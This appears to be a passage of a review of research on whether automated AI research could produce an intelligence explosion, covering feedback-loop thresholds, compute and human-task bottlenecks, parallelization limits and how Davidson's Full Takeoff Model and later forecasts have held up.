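Automation here means work done by AI running on chips, whereas the 81% of tasks that Jones and Tonetti attribute to machines includes every kind of machine, from tractors to lifts. When σ is 1, an input's share of tasks equals its share of income. Computers receive about 3% of American income, so in that case they perform about 3% of tasks, well below the threshold.

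The low threshold depends mostly on chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.32. If β for chips were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 30%. Forethought notes that experts think current chip-making methods are nearing fundamental limits, but still expects the return to chip research to be comfortably above 1. The chip loop is also slow. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can deploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An economy that only just crossed the threshold might accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

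The simulation by Davidson and his co-authors goes well past the threshold. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, matches recent trends in AI progress, and reaches infinity within six years. The small version shows why the 5% can matter. Fully automated software research with a β of 1 contributes 1, which on its own gives steady growth. Automating 5% of everything else adds 0.05 × 6.32, or about 0.32, and the total of 1.32 makes growth explosive.

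The small version sets σ at 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. Davidson and his co-authors find that these bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

Under the previous section's formula with σ = 0.5, research effort quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves, if automated tasks become free and people move to the remaining ones. If the human share halved at regular intervals, research effort would grow exponentially and technology would settle into steady growth. An explosion requires the halvings to come at ever shorter intervals, so progress in AI must also speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

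Forethought, which also adds up the strength of the loops, roughly estimates a 75% chance that software and chip design together would accelerate, and a 90% chance if robots also build the chips. These odds are not independent, because every loop would be weaker if more intelligence turned out to help research very little.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's partly automated research is close to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving out the slower economic loops, they calculate that each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

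This threshold depends on two estimates. The first is the return to research, r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. If r is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. The second is how much capability better software brings. Across past models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. The threshold is therefore a rise in research effort of roughly 15% per ECI point.

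Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows vary widely, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from 2.5-fold a year, for the main phase of training at the largest scale, to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled every year in each case, the threshold would change as follows:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
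|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. It should be an average of the growth in staff, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each, but companies do not publish that breakdown. Cunningham and colleagues use growth rates for staff and chips, and assume that spending on running AI researchers was still small. If total effort had grown fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23% instead of 15%.

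The observed gain is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold but above the 7% in the last row of the table. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not found a clear productivity gain from AI. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point.

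Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point. The fourfold figure also measures only people's productivity, while research effort includes the computing used for experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, which is one estimate of their share of the cost of training a model, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

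But an average over 16 points can understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also suggest estimating the gain from how well more computing at the time of use can make up for a less capable model. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. A one-point improvement would then raise total research effort by 15% only if running AI researchers accounted for at least half of all research spending. No public figure exists for that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level,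 we can't tell how close it is to half.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish more about how much they use AI than about how much it speeds up their progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's research decisions with human researchers'. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

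Chan and colleagues cite later figures from Anthropic showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Most of that rise came after the survey behind the 9% estimate, so the estimate may already be out of date.

Writing more code does not necessarily speed up research. METR compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' result comes from a single run.

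Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its chief later described self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace as ideas get harder to find, and AI may be supplying much of the increase. Observers could see a self-sustaining acceleration directly only if progress sped up while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, but the leading laboratories have been adding both.

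## What could hold automated research back?

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers could still make slow progress. The researchers might lack the chips to test their ideas, need a person to do something AI can't, repeat one another's work, or have to wait for one training run to finish before planning the next. The idea equation leaves out all of these limits when AI does the research. In the equation, doubling the AI workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

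### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to think and more chips to test what they come up with. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software can keep enlarging the workforce, but each researcher gets a smaller share of the computing available for experiments. Whether progress then stalls depends on σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace experimental computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require:

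- If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing, and an explosion needs only an r above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. If labour and computing matter equally, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, the shortage of computing caps research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

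They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages in that decade. If a company responds to a 1% fall in the relative price of computing by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58. If that is right, researchers could make up for scarce computing fairly easily, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully.

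That calculation treats a unit of computing as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But the best models grew enormously over that decade, so a near-full-scale experiment came to need far more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of near-full-scale experiments a company can run as the input. They measure this as the company's research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its models. This estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although negative values are impossible in their model. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

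Both results come from the same spending pattern, in which computing took a growing share of what companies spent on research. Suppose the price of computing fell to a tenth while the largest training runs grew 100-fold, making a full-scale experiment ten times more expensive. If the input is computing itself, it got cheaper and still took a larger share of spending, so companies must have been using it to replace other things, and σ is above 1. The same rise in share puts σ below 1 if the input is full-scale experiments, because these got more expensive and companies must have found them hard to do without.

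The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of full-scale experiments never changes, so the estimate of −0.10 comes from data in which one of the two inputs does not vary.

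The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Computing becomes a bottleneck below 1, so the 0.89 estimate changes the conclusion, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

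The size of the bottleneck also matters. If labour and computing start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort roughly 300-fold when σ is 0.89, but could not raise it at all when σ is 0.

Much also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI got better at predicting from a small training run how a large one would turn out, the same chips would support more useful experiments. Forethought suggests that AI could also get around the bottleneck by continuing to improve algorithms, which has made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that such improvements help experiments and final training runs equally. If a company uses them to train a more capable model on the same chips, a full-scale experiment still takes up as large a share of those chips. Forethought's workaround therefore depends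 on results from smaller experiments carrying over to larger ones, which they don't always do, as the earlier example of the transformer shows.

### Tasks that only people can do

Whitfill and Wu assume an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. In the usual idea equation, enough mediocre researchers can always replace one genius. To avoid this assumption, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

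Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do. However many AI researchers there are, research capacity cannot exceed

h^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could achieve on their own. Here σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one research task can replace another. The formula has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's for the whole economy. If σ is 0 and only people can do half the tasks, they can do those tasks twice as fast by concentrating on them, so capacity doubles.

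| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 130,000 times |

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 but allows for values from 0 to 0.83. Research capacity also cannot exceed the combined number of human and AI researchers. If the AI workforce is equivalent to 19 times the human one, capacity is at most 20 times the human-only level, even if AI can do 99% of tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same AI workforce more thinly, and that workforce grows only if AI becomes more efficient.

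A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that for each doubling of effort, efficiency doubles 1.07 times (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the ceiling doubles 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency figure is a version of r, based mainly on the computing needed to run AI rather than to train it. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts the return only just above 1.

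Estimating capability takes more steps. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests as a guide to how research work divides into short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people.

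METR's tests may be a poor guide to the last research tasks left to people, though. Ord points out that AI could reach an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, because an infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do tasks of the tested kind without fail. If the remaining research tasks depend on such abilities, the human share could shrink much more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

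To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range based on published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and in another 37%, only the return for efficiency was not. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data about past AI development.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combines estimates of this rate, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues produced both the highest and the lowest. Their higher estimate, 3.2-fold a year, comes from the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Their lower one, about 9% a year, includes only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. If research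 staff grow at the rate Tadepalli uses, the efficiency return would be about 1.4 with the higher estimate and about 0.1 with the lower.

Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, because the central estimate is so close to 1. If the true value were at the top of the 95% interval, the efficiency return would have to fall by 60%.

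The model leaves out computing for experiments and never reaches full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent that only as greater efficiency. Still, like Davidson and colleagues' model, it can produce an explosion before AI can do every research task.

AI could also be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that may fade. Suppose two necessary steps in training each use half the computing, and AI reduces the computing for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other step. Some improvements also have a maximum. If software runs a chip at 50% of its full speed, better code can at most double that speed.

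### How many researchers can work at once

In standard growth models, a laboratory can reach any speed of progress by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

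At any moment, then, only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell calls the technology that determines this number parallelization technology. It covers ways to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at the same time is one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. Once the workforce reaches the ceiling, extra researchers add nothing until this technology improves. Trammell describes three cases:

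- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but does not make it keep rising.

In the idea equation, with λ at 1.4 and β at 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 24% less time than the last. If the ceiling holds research back and rises by 80% each time efficiency doubles, each doubling takes only 12% less time than the last, so progress still accelerates, but more gently. If the ceiling rises by only 64%, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

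Estimates of r from past data don't show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of organising them. If so, the ceiling would have had little effect on past growth, but it could matter a great deal once the workforce grows a thousandfold. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

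AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI could also speed up research without more copies, for example by choosing experiments better.

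*Infrathon* (2026) provides some early evidence on how well AI research divides into parallel work. It tested how well AI agents optimise the software that AI runs on, comparing one long run with the best of two or four shorter, independent runs that used the same total computing. The long run did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. On small, self-contained operations, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with it on three of them.

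This suggests that agents working on larger problems gain from building on their earlier results. But the agents in the short runs could not share their findings, so the test doesn't show what a coordinated team could do. Four agents are also far fewer than the millions a laboratory might run.

### Steps that take time

Even a perfectly coordinated team has to wait for some results. Ord uses the term generation time for the length of one trip around the feedback loop, from one improvement to the next one that builds on it. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker squeals because of a similar loop. If they were 30 metres apart, the sound would get louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel back to the microphone. In AI, the loop might take months if every round needs a new training run, or seconds if an agent is only rewriting the software tools around it.

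The idea equation has no such steps, because every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord instead models progress as a series of rounds, each with its own gain and duration. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity and the durations add up to a finite time.

If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even a small, fixed gain per round adds up to infinity. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years. But the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't be completed by any date, however large the gain from each.

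Growth can still outpace every exponential, as it does in Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A from the first section. Such growth could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting level. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 120 billion billion after three. The idea equation cannot produce growth of this kind, but once rounds have a minimum length, such growth becomes the normal form of acceleration. The example from Li and colleagues in the first section, with its three-month delay, belongs to this class.

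Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The shortest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, change only a small part of the system and probably soon run out of improvements. Better algorithms can shorten training runs, but not indefinitely. Suppose each round improves AI by 10%, and the time per round falls from six months to one week. Growth rises from 21% a year to about 140-fold a year as the rounds get shorter, then stays at that rate until AI approaches some other limit, such as the best its hardware allows.

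### Which limits would prevent an explosion?

A shortage of computing for experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing (σ) stayed below 1. Research effort would reach a ceiling, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. But companies would keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so research effort could keep growing at roughly that rate even if σ were near 0.

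Human-only tasks would also prevent an explosion if they permanently made up a fixed share of research, either because AI could not do them or because a laboratory insisted on human review. But at Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a human share of 3% would allow about 8,000 times as much research effort as people could manage alone. With a λ of 0.5, progress could at first be about 90 times faster, or roughly a year's progress every four days.

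Coordination problems would only delay an explosion, unless the maximum number of researchers who could contribute usefully rose too slowly. If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity in finite time. If each generation also brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually stops accelerating and settles at a steady rate. That rate could still be dangerously fast. Ord notes that even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress into each year.

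In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill review several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of computing power for training and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty about σ between labour and computing by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, σ is low.

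Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and the same fixed period to work on it. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before they start to duplicate work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find. The most useful data for Tadepalli's model would be how quickly the leading AI models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

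Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. That would help because growth rates alone can't show where accelerating growth will lead. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity. A process that would reach infinity within a finite time could look much the same over those three months.

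## What do compute-centric takeoff models add, and how have they held up?

The research models in the last two sections describe what happens once AI can do much of the research. Compute-centric takeoff models are also meant to forecast when that will be. They tie the tasks AI can do to the effective compute used to train it, so a forecast of effective compute also gives a forecast of automation. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) was the template for later models of this kind.

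### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The model starts with how much computing it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess, in a summary for Open Philanthropy, is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The guess builds on Bio Anchors, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain and evolution as points of comparison. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 300 billion times fewer, but better algorithms reduce the number needed.

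Davidson then estimates the gap in effective training compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The best guess is 10,000-fold, but the evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested closer to 100-fold. Davidson considered anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold plausible.

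How fast developers cross the gap depends on how efficient their algorithms are, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much they spend on the largest training run. In the model, investment in all three speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson calls this "wake up", because investors and governments then notice what AI could be worth. Afterwards, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and global spending on chips doubles about every three years.

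A simple version of the calculation, which assumes no help from AI, puts takeoff at about eight years. Using a larger share of the world's chips increases effective compute tenfold fairly quickly. The remaining 1,000-fold increase has to come from better algorithms, better chips and higher total spending, which together multiply effective compute by ten about every two and a half years.

Automation shortens this. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in chip research, software research and the wider economy, each of which has its own version of the task equation from the first section. With σ at about 0.67, as Davidson sets it, automating half of all research tasks at least doubles research output, and raises it eightfold if AI labour is unlimited. These gains lead to larger training runs, which automate more tasks.

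| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 years |

In the 10,000 runs, a tenth of the takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth lasted more than 12.5. The median is lower than five years partly because some combinations of inputs implied that AI could already do far more than it could in 2022. Davidson replaced those combinations, which reduced the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The runs also allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

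The median date for full automation was 2043. The mathematical *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for takeoff. Davidson also expected that, unless people deliberately slowed down, it would take less than a year to go from full automation to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially every cognitive task.

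### Which inputs matter most

To find out what drove these results, Davidson moved one input at a time from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The training requirement changed takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. Next came λ, the return to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The strength of human bottlenecks in research mattered somewhat less, as did how far AI can make up for less training by thinking longer.

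Davidson also reran the model with a much lower training requirement, around 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. The median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. If full automation is not far beyond today's AI, the gap can't be very wide. Developers would also start crossing it while using only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it just by using more chips.

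Epoch AI wrote the project's software, and its description of that software, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input while holding the others at their best guesses can mislead here because the inputs interact. For example, a faster increase in the share of chips does much more to close a 100-fold gap than a million-fold one.

### A harder finish and an earlier start

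One result of the model looks like a mistake. Raising the assumed requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations, while keeping the requirement for 20% automation at 10³², makes the investment boom begin about two and a half years sooner.

This happens because the model's code also uses the gap between 20% and 100% to set how difficulty is spaced among the easier tasks. Widening that gap widens the steps below 20% too, so the easiest tasks need less computing. In this example, the computing required to automate 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of its previous value.

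Davidson defends this assumption by arguing that if the harder tasks lie close together in difficulty, the easier ones probably do as well. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails if the last tasks are hard for some special reason, such as a shortage of training data. Most users would never notice the assumption, but changing the code so that the upper gap no longer affects the easier tasks removes the odd result and lengthens takeoff in this example from about 8.6 years to 11.

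In a related result with a better explanation, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner if the requirement for full automation stays fixed. This happens because moderately capable AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with research. Davidson presents this as a lesson about the world as well as the model, but it holds only if whatever widens the gap changes nothing else. If the gap is wide because AI fits badly into existing workflows, for example, the same problem would probably make early AI less useful in research. The model predicts a slower takeoff and a later date for full automation when it combines a ten-million-fold gap with a σ of 0.44 instead of 0.67 and no way to make up for less training with more computation at runtime.

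The model also has a fixed list of tasks, while new ones keep appearing in real economies. Davidson suggests allowing for this by lowering σ and counting the new tasks in the training requirement. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a user would need a rough estimate of that length before running the model that is supposed to calculate it.

### Doubts about the equations

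Open Philanthropy invited outside experts to comment on the draft. One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought the draft was close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, but warned that the forms of its equations "could just be completely off". The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

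The most specific objection is to the definition of effective compute as physical computing multiplied by software efficiency. This definition implies that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor, but transformers help large runs more. If the measurements the reviewer cited held from 10²⁴ operations to 10³⁶, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, would become about 150 times larger than the model assumes. A few more inventions of this kind could make the estimate of software progress wrong by a factor of millions.

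The reviewer also doubted the evidence for the 10,000-fold gap. How AI improves at Go, for instance, is weak evidence about the distance between the easiest and the hardest paid work. Several of Davidson's figures were minimum estimates, so averaging them gives too low an answer. On this point, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than the model predicted.

Overall, though, the reviewer expected a faster and earlier takeoff. A new prompting method or a change in how models reason might "rapidly" complete it within a few years, and the model could not represent such a jump. Davidson accepted that the model assumes continuous progress, put the chance of a large jump around the human level at about 6%, and added roughly ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. He made these adjustments by judgement, outside the model's equations.

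### What later models add

Davidson called the model's treatment of investment "hacky" because spending speeds up after wake-up at rates the user chooses. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment within the model. When expected returns from AI rise, more money goes into computing and research, and the resulting growth affects what is worth investing in next. Adjustment costs in the model make very rapid expansion expensive, which limits how much can usefully be invested at once, even in a promising technology. The paper calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate research, where such models connect the economy to the climate.

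The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on what happens inside an AI company, and forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when AI will reach superintelligence. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but the value of those experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good ones and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get research effort, which enters the idea equation from the first section.

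Taste gives the model a feedback loop that doesn't need more experiments. Better software makes AI a better judge of what to try, which improves the software further. If each doubling of effective compute improves taste by *m* doublings, progress can accelerate through taste alone when *m* is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This happens in 38% of simulations with the inputs preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. The median time from automated coding to superintelligence is five years, because many simulations without this acceleration still reach superintelligence quickly.

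Unlike in Davidson's model, AI doesn't speed up chip design or manufacturing in this one, because the user sets the path of chip supply. Lifland and co-developer Daniel Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. The December 2025 version predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes that partial automation speeds up research less.

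The AI Futures Model uses 33 parameters to capture this detail, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. The simpler model's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The note concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI even without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste.

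METR's time horizons are an influential input to the AI Futures Model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explores what would follow if the horizons began to double every month, which its author thinks unlikely but possible. Starting from 87 hours, the horizon would double seven times by the end of 2026 and reach 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 131 days, it would reach only about 270 hours over the same seven months.

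### The forecasts against events

So far, the 2023 inputs look too slow. Davidson made the deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency for training advanced AI would double every two and a half years. At that rate, software would have become about seven times as efficient between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 700 times for matching GPT-2. Progress on an old, small model may overstate progress at the frontier, but the gap between the two figures is very large. Davidson noted in 2023 that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

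Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that this total includes later training stages such as reinforcement learning. According to a reply in the thread, the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

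Compute-centric models can accommodate this because "compute" in them means effective compute, which includes gains from algorithms. Kaplan also still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. However, nobody can measure effective compute well enough to test the Full Takeoff Model.

The table below shows what share of cognitive tasks an AI trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 should be able to do, based on the training run's effective compute in 2020 terms and the spacing in Davidson's code. Every row keeps the gap at 10,000-fold. The first row uses Davidson's rate of software progress, and the others use rates from the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

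| Yearly growth in software efficiency since 2020 | Effective compute | Share of tasks if full automation needs 10³⁶ | Share if it needs 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0% | 17% |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | 0% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 10³² | 20% | 100% |

The combination in the bottom right corner is wrong, because AI plainly can't do every cognitive task yet. The zeros are hard to believe too, because Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and Davidson assumed AI research would be only somewhat easier to automate than other work. The other combinations are harder to rule out. Events since 2023 therefore count against Davidson's central inputs much more than against the model's structure, but a structure that can fit such different outcomes hasn't passed a demanding test.

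Some evidence also counts against the structure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

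That is close to what the invited reviewer had in mind. In the Full Takeoff Model, software improves as spending on research accumulates, and a new way of using models doesn't suddenly change the trend. Davidson included an option for AI to make up for less training by thinking for longer, and found that it brought full automation about five years closer. The reviewer objected that this option was switched off in the version under review. So the model could represent part of what reasoning models do, but it didn't predict when they would arrive or how much they would matter.

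Other forecasts from the period erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. His own forecast, more optimistic than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

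One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This suggests the December 2025 model may have overcorrected by moving the forecast for coding automation several years later. But being nearly right about 2026 doesn't show that the later and much stranger parts of the scenario are right.

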